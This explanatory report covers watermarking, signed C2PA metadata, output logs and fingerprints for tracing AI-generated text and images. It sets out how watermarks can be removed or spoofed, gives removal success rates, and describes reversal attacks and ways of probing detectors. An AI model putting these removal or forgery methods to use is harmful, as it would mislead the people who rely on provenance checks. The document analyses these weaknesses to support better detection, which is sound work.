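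A mark in the weights, such as Stable Signature or GaussMark, survives further training longer when that training makes smaller changes to the parts of the model that carry it. Light training to teach an image model a new style might leave most of the mark intact. Long training on unmarked material would probably weaken it, because the model learns to imitate that material and nothing in the training preserves the mark.

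Cryptographers have proved that a mark in a language model's weights can be impossible to remove without making the text worse, provided that the attacker doesn't know too much about what good text looks like. An attacker who knew enough could train a new model instead. In experiments with two small models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, the strongest attack reduced the detection rate to 50% only when the quality of the text had fallen to zero out of 100. This is encouraging for future models, but people have already downloaded models that have no mark.

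Partial watermark coverage still helps because many people use popular tools and don't try to hide that they did. By May 2026, Google had watermarked more than 100 billion pictures and videos, according to Rijo. A detector can identify many of these, but a file in which it finds no watermark may still be AI-generated.

Partial coverage also works better against accounts than against single pictures. In AI Forensics' 2025 audit, accounts that specialise in mass-producing AI content made more than 80% of the AI posts in TikTok's search results. Suppose such an account uses a generator that marks every picture, 70% of the marks survive, and a detector finds 90% of those, so that it catches 63% of the pictures. If the chances are independent, checking five pictures will reveal at least one mark more than 99% of the time. If the account instead uses an open-weight model that adds no watermark,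 checking more pictures won't help.

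## Removal and forgery

Someone can remove a watermark from AI-generated content, or try to get the provider blamed by forging one on content that its system never produced. Robustness is a watermark's resistance to removal and ordinary damage, and unforgeability is its resistance to false attribution. Providers want both, but improving one tends to weaken the other.

### One changed word

Suppose a town council asks an AI system to draft a 200-token notice about a burst sewer. The notice includes the sentence "Tests show the tap water is unsafe to drink." Someone replaces "unsafe" with "safe" and passes the notice on.

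Suppose the system uses green lists with γ = 0.5 and hashes the four preceding tokens, and 140 of the notice's 200 tokens are green. The original notice then has a z of 40/7.07, or about 5.7. Replacing one word can change the colour at that position and of the next four tokens, because their context includes the changed word. Even if all five went from green to red, the notice would still have 135 green tokens and a z of about 4.9, above the threshold of 4.

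The detector still correctly reports a watermark, since the system chose 199 of the 200 tokens. But a reader who sees the result may well conclude that the provider's system told people to drink contaminated water. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, call this "piggyback spoofing".

A digital signature would not have this problem, because changing a single character invalidates it. But correcting a typo would also destroy the evidence that AI wrote the notice. Puccetti finds the same conflict across methods for marking text. Methods that survive heavy editing are open to spoofing, and the unforgeable ones are easy to remove.

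### What counts as a forgery

Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, give exact definitions in which the attacker can send prompts to the watermarked model, read its answers and check any text with the detector.

- A mark is *robust* if the attacker can't feasibly produce a text that is close to one of these answers but that the detector fails to flag.
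- A mark is *unforgeable* if the attacker can't feasibly produce a text that is far from all of these answers but that the detector still flags.

With both properties, the detector flags a text if and only if it is close to something the model wrote for that user.

Unforgeability is a stronger guarantee than the soundness that Christ and colleagues proved for their scheme. Soundness covers only text written independently of the key, which excludes text by someone who has studied thousands of marked answers. According to Puccetti, outsiders with enough marked text can partly learn to imitate some watermarks, though this takes considerable expertise.

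False attribution can also happen by accident. Puccetti describes a study in which a language model picked up a detectable watermark from its training data when as little as 5% of that data was marked. A model trained on web pages that include a lot of Claude's writing might therefore produce text that triggers Anthropic's detector.

By these definitions, the altered notice isn't a forgery. It differs from the original by one word, so a robust detector is supposed to flag it. Counting changed words can't distinguish a reversed meaning from a corrected typo, and Lin and colleagues doubt that any single measure of closeness could settle every question of attribution.

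### How text marks fare under ordinary changes

Puccetti's and Fritz's studies for the European Commission draw mainly on tests that other researchers ran.

Puccetti rates how well each method withstands editing, using a text of about 200 words as the standard case. The lowest of the five ratings means that any change is enough to lower detection, and the highest means that half of the words must be changed. Signed metadata gets the lowest rating, watermarks get the middle one, and output logs are one level above watermarks.

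For a watermark that hashes the preceding tokens, a simple formula shows why scattered edits do so much damage. If each token has a chance f of being replaced and the hash covers h preceding tokens, a token keeps its original score only if it and all h tokens before it survive. The share of the signal that remains is about

(1 − f)^(h+1).

With h = 4, changing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of the signal, so a z of 8 falls to about 4.7. Changing 25% leaves 24%, and z falls to 1.9. With h = 1, changing 25% would leave 56% of the signal and a z of 4.5. A shorter context therefore makes the watermark more robust, but shorter contexts also recur more often, which makes the pattern easier to learn and imitate.

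Edits that are close together weaken the watermark less than scattered edits do. If a student rewrites only the last quarter of an essay, the other three quarters keep their signal and z falls from 8 to about 6.

Some watermarks avoid the problem by following a secret sequence of numbers instead of hashing neighbouring tokens. Puccetti reports that researchers could reliably detect one such mark in as few as 35 tokens, even after replacing up to half of them at random, though the result depended heavily on the entropy of the text. According to Rijo, detection of OpenAI's text watermark fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI's mark is the one people will encounter.

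The evidence on whether text watermarks survive paraphrasing is mixed. Puccetti names paraphrasing as one of the main obstacles to adopting them, but also cites a study by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in which paraphrases often left stretches of the original long enough to carry the watermark. Both can be true, because a light rewording of a long article leaves many such stretches, while a thorough rewrite of one paragraph may leave none.

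A mark can survive rewording better if it depends on the meaning of sentences rather than on individual words. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* that this requires the provider to run extra models or generate several candidate sentences.

Translation replaces every word, so a watermark in the choice of words doesn't survive it. Puccetti mentions a method designed to resist translation but gives no detection rates for it. If another AI system translates the text and adds its own watermark, a detector will identify that system instead of the original author.

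Screenshots are much less of a problem for text. A screenshot preserves the words, so text-recognition software can recover them along with the watermark, as long as it doesn't misread too many.

### How image marks fare

Fritz recommends repeating the detection test on pictures after JPEG compression at quality 75 and 50, after blurring and resizing, and after cropping to the central 80%. Fritz considers current marks moderately robust. They can survive simple changes like these, but heavy compression, large crops or added noise may break them.

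Fritz gives no detection rates for these changes, so the best figures still come from Google's own test, in which SynthID-O survived the most severe combinations of everyday alterations 98% of the time. A screenshot usually only resizes and recompresses a picture, so a good mark should survive it, as SynthID did in the McConnell case. A photograph of a screen also adds glare and an angle, which may be why Google's detector missed one in EBU Spotlight's test.

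These results give little evidence of how well the mark holds up against someone trying to defeat it. Fritz doubts that any method could fully withstand another AI system regenerating the picture, and expects a continuing arms race.

### The argument that no strong watermark is possible

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that the attacker must eventually win this race. They call a watermark *strong* if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the content significantly worse. A *weak* watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes. Their theorem says that strong watermarks are impossible if three premises hold:

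1. The detector rarely flags content that is independent of the key.
2. The attacker can judge whether a new output answers the prompt as well as the marked one does.
3. The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and a feasible number of them can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

It follows that the attacker can almost always obtain an unmarked output that is at least as good as the original.

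The proof relies on the idea that after a long enough series of changes, the output no longer depends on the starting text. It is then effectively a random good answer with no connection to the key, so by the first premise, the detector will rarely flag it. Making the detector more sensitive doesn't solve the provider's problem, because it would then also flag other people's work.

The theorem applies to both text and pictures. The attacker doesn't need to have the key or know which watermark the provider uses, and can work with a much weaker model than the provider's.

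Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can judge the quality of an answer because checking one is generally no harder than producing one. The attacker could even ask the marked model to judge. As for small changes, they point out that watermarking only works when a prompt has many good answers. If there is only one, the attacker can't change it, but the provider can't mark it either.

They also tested the idea on three text watermarks with a small Llama 2 model. Average detection scores fell below the threshold, while GPT-4's ratings of the text's quality dropped only slightly.

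### Testing the premises

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these premises hold in practice. To check whether repeated changes remove all traces of a text's origin, the researchers ran 4,555 tests in which a language model had to identify which of two original answers an altered text came from. Some of the texts had gone through as many as 1,000 rounds of changes. If no traces had remained, the model would have been right about half the time. It was right in 98.8% of the tests, and two stronger models answered the rest correctly.

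This is good evidence that the proof's third premise failed for these methods, but not that the watermarks survived, because a text can lose its watermark while still resembling the original. A translation, for instance, is easy to match to its source even though the watermark is gone.

The third premise may also face a more basic obstacle. Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that good answers may form separate "islands". An attacker who turns one good story into a completely different one through small changes may have to pass through versions that make no sense, which the attacker's quality check would reject.

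The premise about judging quality also held only in part. The researchers tested how well AI judges could predict human verdicts on 795 altered texts, which people had compared with the originals. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, achieved an F1 score of 77%, a measure that counts both missed and mistaken verdicts. Such errors add up over a long series of changes.

Harel-Canada and colleagues then measured how often repeated changes removed the watermark. They tested three watermarks on essays, news articles and stories written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On average, 26% of attempts succeeded. Volunteers compared a sample of the successes with the originals and judged that about 60% of them were worse. Excluding those lowers the success rate to about 10%.

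That average probably understates the risk from a determined attacker, who would avoid the methods that hardly ever work. The most successful combination of method and watermark reached almost 49% even after the human review. The AI judges also dated from 2025 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues predicted that better models would make their premises easier to satisfy, and Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better judges could make such attacks viable.

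Removing a watermark can also be slow. One method took 213 seconds per change, so the 100 changes that the researchers allowed would take nearly six hours for a single text. This would stop a spammer who needs thousands of messages, but not someone who needs one convincing document. Anyone with an unmarked model of similar quality can use that instead and avoid having to remove a watermark.

### Whether the result is still the same content

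Zhang and colleagues' theorem on removing a mark requires only that the new output be an equally good response to the prompt. If the prompt was to write an essay, any other essay that would get the same grade will do. Puccetti summarises the theorem as showing that someone can remove a mark while keeping a text's meaning, but the theorem allows the meaning to change.

This is enough for a student who wants to cheat or a propagandist who needs any persuasive article on a topic, but not for someone who wants to hide the origin of a particular text, such as a contract whose clauses must stay the same. The more closely the content has to match the original, the fewer changes are acceptable and the less the theorem applies.

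Harel-Canada and colleagues' results therefore don't refute the theorem. It still means that no provider can promise a watermark that withstands every attacker, but the experiments show that removal can be slow, unreliable and damaging to the text. Zhang and colleagues see uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping AI text out of training data, tracing exact copies, and making cheating or misinformation harder.

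### Marks that only the provider can make

The theorem concerns removal, so it doesn't rule out a mark that nobody can forge. Lin and colleagues construct one from digital signatures. In outline, the software computes a short digest of the text, signs it with a private key, and hides the result in the model's choice of words. Unlike an ordinary digest, which changes completely when one letter changes, this one lets the detector check whether a text is still close to the one the provider signed.

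Anyone can check such a mark with a public key, but only the holder of the private key can create one. The scheme is also undetectable, in Christ and colleagues' sense, to anyone without the keys.

Lin and colleagues add a property they call recoverability, which lets the detector reconstruct the original wording of a slightly altered passage. With it, a reader of the altered notice could see that the model wrote "unsafe" where the circulating version has "safe", and could decide who was responsible. A teacher could similarly compare a model's text with a student's edited version.

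The guarantees cover only substitutions of the same length, not insertions or deletions, because adding or deleting a word shifts everything after it. Length is likely to be another problem. A digital signature usually takes up hundreds of bits, far more than current text watermarks can carry, so a 200-token notice may well be too short to hold one.

### Marks that reveal tampering

Feng and colleagues take a different approach and put two marks into the same text. Both use tournaments like SynthID-Text's, but with separate keys. The robust mark hashes only the preceding token, while the fragile mark hashes all the text so far. The detector combines the two results:

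| Robust mark | Fragile mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | Intact |
| Found | Not found | Tampered |
| Not found | Not considered | No watermark |

Suppose both marks have a z-score of 5.5 in the original notice, the threshold for each is 3, and "unsafe" is the 60th token. Replacing that word affects the robust mark at only two tokens, so its score stays at about 5.4. But the fragile mark remains only in the first 59 tokens, so its score falls to about 1.6, and the verdict is "tampered".

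Feng and colleagues tested the method on two small models, with 500 texts for each combination of model and prompt collection. At a false positive rate of 1%, its detection rate for tampering was over 66 percentage points higher than that of the best single watermark, and the two were about equally good at recognising that edited text came from the model.

Bileve, an earlier scheme that Puccetti cites as a possible answer to spoofing, used a signature as its fragile part. Feng and colleagues report that the signature could fail even on unedited text, because the detector may split the text into different tokens than the model produced. Their method instead hashes the visible characters and ignores differences in spacing or invisible characters.

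A verdict of "tampered" means only that the wording has changed. Correcting a typo produces the same verdict as reversing a warning. So does honestly quoting a single paragraph, because the fragile mark depends on the preceding text, which the quotation leaves out. A change near the end may go undetected, since it affects few tokens. Unlike a scheme with recoverability, the verdict doesn't show what the original said.

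Signed metadata could also reveal the change, but only while it stays attached to the notice.

### Limits on detector queries

Someone trying to remove or imitate a mark benefits from being able to check whether an attempt has worked. The 26% success rate in Harel-Canada and colleagues' results was for attackers who had no access to the detector. If they had been able to watch the score and stop at its lowest point, the rate would have been 36%. Both rates are from before the human review of quality.

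A provider can make this harder by requiring an account, limiting daily checks, and watching for people who submit many slightly different versions of the same text. A fact-checker may need only a few checks per story, while an attacker may need hundreds.

These limits slow attackers but don't stop them, since one person can open several accounts. The provider can also hide the score and report only whether it found a mark. But honest users would also lose the score, which is more informative than a yes-or-no result.

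### Who should be able to use the detector

Providers currently differ on this. Google's and OpenAI's picture detectors are open to the public, while Anthropic restricts access to its text detector.

Open access to a watermark detector lets people who encounter content check it themselves. A watermark does little for a voter looking at a suspicious picture if only the company that made the generator can read it. Open access also lets outsiders measure the detector's error rates. Without it, Phan and colleagues note, auditors have to rely on the provider's interface or its word. That reliance is uncomfortable when auditors are investigating whether the provider's own system produced something harmful.

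Providers may restrict access to detection partly for security. Repeated queries can help an attacker, and anyone who obtains the secret key of an ordinary watermark could use it to forge the mark. Phan and colleagues accept that keeping detection private can reduce the risk of forgery. Restriction can also protect innocent people. A teacher who doesn't know about base rates may treat a single positive result as proof of cheating, but a provider can require approved users to learn what a result means.

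Fritz considers giving the detector to platforms and, on request, to the police, but objects that this would reduce transparency and outside scrutiny. Fritz also warns against relying on secrecy for security and prefers methods that stay secure when attackers know how they work. This is a good reason to publish the algorithm, but a provider can do that and still keep the key secret.

The right balance between open and restricted access to detectors probably differs between pictures and text. Fake pictures can reach millions of people within hours, so many need to be checked quickly, and a false alarm often harms no one in particular. A text detector is more likely to decide what happens to one student or employee, so misreading its result does more harm. Even so, restricted access is hard to justify unless independent experts can test the detector. The EU's code of practice has its own rule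 on this.

Puccetti proposes a central service, run by a trusted authority, that would check a text for signed metadata and then pass the text to each participating provider's detector. The public could use it without seeing any keys, and the authority could enforce the same query limits for everyone. The authority would still have to trust the providers' answers.

Phan and colleagues describe recent work on zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let a provider prove it ran its detector correctly without revealing the key. Auditors may then no longer have to take the provider's word for the result, though a teacher could still misread it.

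## Signed metadata and its combination with watermarks

A watermark can survive an edit that reverses a text's meaning, and it holds only a short message. Signed metadata has neither weakness, but it is much easier to lose. OpenAI therefore uses both for pictures, and the EU's code of practice also calls for two layers of marking. How well the combination works depends on what the signature covers.

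### How a Content Credential works

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification for the format, sets out how software creates the record. For ChatGPT's picture of the flooded high street, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The software writes *assertions*, which are statements about the picture, such as when and with what tool someone made it. They may include a thumbnail.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short number that changes completely if a single byte does, and stores it as another assertion. The calculation skips the part of the file that will hold the record itself.
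3. It lists all the assertions, with a hash of each, in a *claim*.
4. It signs the claim with the signer's private key.
5. It combines the assertions, claim and signature into a *manifest*, the technical name for a Content Credential, and usually embeds this in the file.

The signature comes with a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds the signing key. C2PA keeps a trust list of authorities that issue certificates to products conforming to its rules. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, checking tools that conform to the rules must consult this list.

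To check the picture, a tool recomputes the file's hash, tests the signature with the matching public key, and traces the certificate back to an authority on the list. The signing software should also obtain a time-stamp from an independent authority, because without one the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires or is revoked.

If someone edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software writes a new manifest and keeps the old one inside it. It also checks the old manifest against the unedited picture and records the result, because nobody can repeat this check later without the unedited file, as C2PA points out.

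### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of the signing key signed these statements about this file, and that neither the statements nor the signed content has changed since. This proof is much stronger than a watermark's statistical evidence. The chance that two different files share a 256-bit hash by accident is about one in 10⁷⁷.

The signature doesn't prove that the signed statements are true. Someone could point a camera at a screen showing an AI picture, and the camera would correctly certify that it had taken a photograph. C2PA also separates assertions the signer makes from those it passes on, such as a caption a user typed. The signer is usually the company behind the software or camera, so the signature needn't identify the user.

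How far the statements can be trusted also depends on where they were signed. In a data centre, the company controls both the software and the key. Young and colleagues explain that the owner of an ordinary PC can alter any program on it, including the one that writes manifests, and may get it to sign false statements. Phones and some high-end cameras offer better protection than PCs. Version 2.3 of the standard, from December 2025, lets certificates reflect how secure the signing device is, but Young and colleagues found no guidance yet on how to show this to the public.

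### How metadata and watermarks fail

A manifest can list every edit and the tool used for each, whereas a watermark might reveal only that one of OpenAI's tools was involved. But screenshots and many platforms remove the manifest, and saving the picture in another format breaks the hash, while a watermark may survive all three.

When a file's hash doesn't match the one in its manifest, the checking tool can warn that the file has changed, though it can't distinguish a harmless conversion from a serious alteration. If the manifest is gone, the file looks like one that never had a manifest. A damaged watermark also gives no warning, because the detector finds nothing.

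### Using a watermark to recover lost metadata

A watermark can hold just a serial number that leads to a stored copy of the full record. Numbering the 100 billion pictures and videos that Google had marked by May 2026 would take 37 bits. SynthID-O's payload has 136 bits, which would leave room for error correction.

C2PA calls a credential with such a link *durable*. If the picture of the flooded street had one, a checking tool could recover the record from a screenshot as follows:

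1. It reads the serial number from the watermark.
2. It finds the watermarking method on C2PA's public list, which can include the address of a lookup service.
3. It sends the number to the service and receives the stored manifest.
4. It confirms that the manifest names the same watermarking method and number.
5. It compares the hash in the manifest with the hash of the screenshot.

The last check will fail because a screenshot is a new file. C2PA notes that a mismatch can mean either that the file has changed or that the lookup found the wrong manifest, and it requires tools to treat the manifest as non-matching. The recovered manifest is still a useful lead. If it contains a thumbnail, a person can compare that with the screenshot.

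The thumbnail also offers some protection against forgery. If someone copies a watermark from one picture to another, the lookup returns the first picture's record. A person would probably notice that the thumbnail doesn't match, but an automatic tool might not. The lookup works only while somebody keeps the database running. A fingerprint can replace the watermark as the link, but different pictures sometimes have the same fingerprint.

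### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues worked out, without testing real files, what a checking tool could conclude from signed metadata, an invisible watermark and a fingerprint together. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a company creates and signs the content in a secure data centre, applies all three methods, and keeps databases that link each watermark and fingerprint to a stored manifest.

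Checking the attached manifest has three possible results: the hash matches, the hash doesn't match, or there is no manifest. The watermark check has five. The watermark may lead to a manifest that matches the file, to one that doesn't, or to one missing from the database. The tool may also find no watermark or be unable to check. The fingerprint check has five similar results, so the three checks together have 75 conceivable combinations of results. Young and colleagues list 60 of them and rate how confident a tool could be in each.

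| Confidence | Combinations | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | The file's hash matches an attached manifest or one found through the watermark |
| Low | 10 | The watermark leads to a stored manifest, but the hash doesn't match |
| Lowest | 18 | Only the fingerprint matches a database entry |
| None | 12 | No method leads to a usable record |

In 16 of the 20 high-confidence combinations, the file still has its manifest and the hash matches, so the other two methods make no difference. In the remaining four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, perhaps because someone replaced it, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that does match.

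All 20 therefore depend on an exact match. A watermark can restore high confidence only if the content is byte-for-byte identical to what the company signed. The screenshot of the flooded street would rate "low" at best, as would most pictures that a platform has compressed.

The counts also don't show how often each case occurs. Young and colleagues expect most files to yield no usable record until more tools and cameras use C2PA.

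### What public checking tools should show

Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, with signed metadata as the default source. Tools that also show weaker results should clearly distinguish them. Investigators, who are used to weighing uncertain evidence, could have separate access to the weaker results. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has some interest in promoting signed metadata, but its concern that people will read too much into weak results is reasonable.

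But showing only high-confidence results would hide much of the useful evidence that watermarks provide. The SynthID watermark in the fake picture of Mitch McConnell was still readable in screenshots, none of which could have matched a stored hash. A public tool could instead report that a watermark links the picture to a company's AI tools but that the file has since changed. This would keep the evidence and still distinguish it from high-confidence results, as requested.

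Tools may also have to explain inconclusive results better as credentials become common. Young and colleagues worry that people will distrust anything without a credential, including genuine footage of human rights abuses filmed by someone whose camera could not attach one.

### Reversal attacks

Some attacks leave the cryptography intact and exploit how people interpret the results. Young and colleagues call these reversal attacks, because they make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real.

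Suppose a politician wants to discredit a genuine photograph. A supporter uses an AI tool to remove a piece of litter from the pavement and circulates the result. The new file has an AI watermark and a valid credential, both of which correctly record that AI edited it. If a checking site shows only the label "AI", many people will conclude that the whole scene is invented. Sites could mark where the edit is and, as Young and colleagues suggest, show a thumbnail of the original so that viewers can see how little has changed.

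In the opposite attack, someone removes the marks from an AI picture and signs it as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. The signature passes every check until somebody reports the theft and the trust list or the certificate's status changes. Ordinary unsigned metadata is even easier to abuse, since anyone can change the date on an old photograph of a flood and present it as today's. Young and colleagues therefore want platforms to distinguish signed from unsigned information.

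The best protection for a real photograph is a signature that the camera adds at the moment of capture. The photographer can then produce the original and show that it hasn't changed since the camera signed it, but this doesn't help people whose cameras can't sign.

### When the two signals disagree

A file can pass both a metadata check and a watermark check even when the two indicate different histories. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, and watermarked them with Meta's Pixel Seal. They signed copies with two manifests. One recorded that an AI model had created the picture, while the other recorded only an edit in a photo editor and left out the field for AI origin.

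When they uploaded two copies of one of these pictures to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site, it labelled the copy with the accurate manifest as AI-generated and the other as edited by a person. The site didn't check for the watermark. It warned that the certificate's issuer was unrecognised, because the researchers had made their own certificate. C2PA says that credentials use the missing field to identify AI's actions, but according to Nemecek and colleagues, the standard doesn't require signers to fill it in.

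Their remedy is to check both signals and compare the results:

| Valid manifest | AI watermark | What a tool can report |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No evidence of origin |
| No | Yes | An AI tool was probably involved |
| Yes | No | Only the manifest's account is available |
| Yes, and it mentions AI | Yes | The signals agree |
| Yes, but it doesn't mention AI | Yes | The signals conflict |

This procedure classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including pictures compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The result is limited evidence of how well it works, because the researchers built the files to fit the categories and the watermark survived in every marked one. They used only one watermark and no genuine photographs. If a weaker watermark had disappeared, only the misleading manifest would have remained, and the procedure would have found no conflict.

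When a file's manifest and watermark conflict, both may be accurate, though Nemecek and colleagues call such a file an "authenticated fake". A person may have edited an AI picture in software that didn't check for a watermark, or used an AI tool to touch up a real photograph before making the final edit. If the manifest merely doesn't mention AI, the watermark is better evidence of whether AI was involved, because a field is easy to leave out and a good detector rarely reports a watermark that isn't there.

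It is harder to know which signal to believe when the manifest lists a camera as the source but a detector finds an AI watermark. Suppose a news agency checks a million pictures with such manifests, and 100 of them are watermarked AI fakes signed with stolen certificates. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and has a false positive rate of 0.1% will flag 90 fakes and about 1,000 genuine photographs, so the manifest is right in about 92% of the conflicts. With a false positive rate of one in a million, the detector would flag only about one genuine photograph and would be right in nearly all of the conflicts.

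So there is no general rule for which signal to trust when the two conflict. A tool should report the conflict, and an investigator can then ask who signed the file, how secure the signing device was and how strong the watermark is. When Nemecek and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no deployed system that compared the signals. OpenAI's public tool now checks for both, which makes a comparison possible for OpenAI's own pictures.

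Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that editing software check for watermarks before signing. This would prevent many innocent conflicts, but the software would need access to other companies' detectors, which some of them restrict.

### Why copied text loses its metadata

Copied plain text has no separate place for metadata, so a record can travel with it only as part of the text. Version 2.3 of C2PA's standard includes a way to do this with variation selectors, invisible characters that normally determine which form of a visible character appears. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can convert a whole manifest into invisible characters and add them to the text. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that this use breaks Unicode's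 rules for variation selectors.

The method is also bulky and fragile. A hypothetical 5,000-byte manifest would add 5,000 invisible characters to a 150-word reply with about 900 visible ones. Someone who copies just one paragraph may miss the manifest, and even if they include it, the hash won't match the shortened text.

C2PA also allows a provider to store the manifest elsewhere, but a checking tool then needs something in the text that leads to it. Giving each of a billion replies its own serial number takes 30 bits, and text watermarks can hold only a few bits. Without a serial number, the provider would have to search its records for the text itself.

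## Output logs and account records

A provider can search its records for a disputed text only if it has kept the text. The output log holds such texts. The account record is separate and may include an email address, payment details and times of use.

A provider may keep either one without the other.

| What the provider keeps | What it can find out about a disputed text |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether its system produced this text or a very similar one |
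| Account records only | Who was using the system at a given time, but not what they received |
| Outputs stored with the account and time | Which account received the text, and when |

Puccetti describes databases that store each text with a timestamp and user ID. Even these records don't show who published the text.

### Searching for a reworded text

Finding an exact copy in a log is easy. The harder case is a text that someone has reworded. Aaronson had mentioned searching the log in 2022, and Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, turned the idea into a tested method, usually called retrieval-based detection:

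1. The provider converts every output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. It converts the disputed text in the same way.
3. It finds the stored vector that is most similar to the new one.
4. It reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

If y′ is the vector of the disputed text and y₁, y₂ and so on are the stored ones, the score is

score = maxᵢ (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|).

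An exact copy scores 1, and rewording lowers the score. A lower threshold catches more reworded texts but also more human writing that happens to resemble something in the log.

To test this, Krishna and colleagues built an AI model that rewords whole paragraphs. They applied its strongest setting to answers from GPT2-XL, a small older model. At a false positive rate of 1%, a green-list detector identified 55.8% of the reworded answers, while a search of 3,000 stored outputs identified 97.8% of them.

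The best results came from BM25, an old search-engine method that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. It beat a method designed to compare meanings, probably because rewording tends to leave names and technical terms unchanged.

The researchers then searched two much larger logs, again at a false positive rate of 1%. One contained AI-generated passages based on books from Project Gutenberg, and the other contained passages based on Wikipedia.

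| Stored outputs | Reworded book passages found | Reworded Wikipedia passages found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| 15 million | 97.3% | 80.4% |

The search also worked poorly on very short texts. In a log of 2 million outputs, it found fewer than a quarter of reworded passages cut to 20 tokens. The share it found rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens.

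Repeatedly rewording a text can also make it harder to find in the logs. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a study in which five rounds of rewording reduced the accuracy of log searches by 75%. The survey adds that it is unclear whether the reworded texts kept their meaning. If they didn't, the search was arguably right to find no match.

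### Larger logs and similar answers

AI companies can store their models' outputs without much difficulty. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's outputs would take up about 5 terabytes a month, roughly the capacity of one portable hard disk. A company that runs AI models in data centres could still manage a hundred times as much.

False matches are a bigger problem. Suppose each stored text has a one-in-a-billion chance of resembling a particular human-written essay closely enough to match. The chance of at least one false match is about 1.5% in a log of 15 million texts and about 86% in a log of 2 billion. A service with five million queries a day would store 2 billion texts in a little over a year. To limit false matches, the provider would have to raise the threshold, and would then miss more reworded texts.

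Krishna and colleagues suggest searching only the period when someone could have generated the text. If a teacher set the essay two weeks before the deadline, the provider only needs to search about 70 million of the 2 billion texts, and the chance of a false match falls to about 7%. They also expect long texts to cause fewer false matches, since two long texts are unlikely to agree throughout. They couldn't test this on billions of outputs, because only a provider has that many.

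The calculation also assumes that false matches are independent, but many people ask chatbots the same questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared answers from different models to the same open-ended prompts and found average similarities of 71–82%. Some answers shared long passages word for word. An essay from one company's model could therefore resemble an answer in another company's log.

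*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that such similarity scores don't show that models have the same ideas. One answer to "Write a metaphor involving time" may compare time to a river and another may compare it to a thief, but the two are still similar because they share a topic, a language and a style. When the researchers compared answers that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was still about 0.7.

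In a log search, a score of 0.7 may mean only that two people answered the same question. But the scale depends on the method. The method Krishna and colleagues used to compare meanings gave human paraphrases an average score of 0.76 and unrelated paragraphs from the same book an average of 0.09. A provider therefore has to set its threshold by experiment, ideally with human answers to the same kinds of question. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formula for the false positive rate like the one for watermarks.

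### What a match shows

Suppose a student writes a 1,000-word essay and asks Claude to correct the commas. Claude returns the whole essay, so a search of the output log would find a near-perfect match, even though the student wrote nearly everything. A watermark test would probably fail to detect Claude's involvement, because Claude chose so few of the words.

The provider could resolve this case by looking at the prompt, which contains the student's original. Prompts would also help when someone generates a long text in many small pieces, each too short to match reliably. For this reason, Krishna and colleagues suggest searching prompts and outputs together. But prompts often contain more private information than outputs, so keeping both makes the log more intrusive.

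A match can mislead in other ways. A model may recite a famous speech it memorised from its training data, and the log would then contain text that a human wrote. Krishna and colleagues propose searching the training data as well, since text that appears in both places is probably memorised. Someone could also paste a rival's article into a chatbot, ask for it back, and present the match as evidence that the rival used AI. Comparing the dates would reveal the deception if the article came out before the log entry.

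Unlike a watermark, a log can also provide strong evidence that a system did *not* produce a text, because a complete log contains every unaltered output. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a provider accused in court of producing something malicious could defend itself this way. The court would need some assurance that the log was complete, and a search might still miss a reworded output.

### Fingerprint databases

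For pictures, sound and video, a provider can store fingerprints instead of full copies. A simple method for pictures divides each one into an 8-by-8 grid and records whether each square is brighter or darker than the average, which gives a 64-bit fingerprint. Compression or a slight colour change will flip few of these bits, so the provider can count two pictures as a match if their fingerprints differ in, say, at most 10 bits.

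If the fingerprint bits of unrelated pictures were like fair coin tosses, about one pair in 100 million would match by accident, so a search of 100 billion stored fingerprints would return about 1,000 unrelated pictures. Real pictures would probably match by accident more often, since many have a bright sky above dark ground. More sophisticated fingerprints produce fewer accidental matches, but Young and colleagues still recommend that a person review possible matches.

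The reviewer needs something to look at, such as a thumbnail, and storing these makes the database much larger. The 100 billion fingerprints would take up only 0.8 terabytes, whereas thumbnails of 10 kilobytes each would take up 1,000 terabytes. Video needs even more storage, because the provider may need fingerprints of many frames and of the soundtrack. Young and colleagues see fingerprints mainly as a tool for investigators in serious cases.

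Fingerprinting is well established. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) gives the example of YouTube's Content ID, which compares videos with a database of copyrighted material. Online services also use fingerprints to find known illegal pictures.

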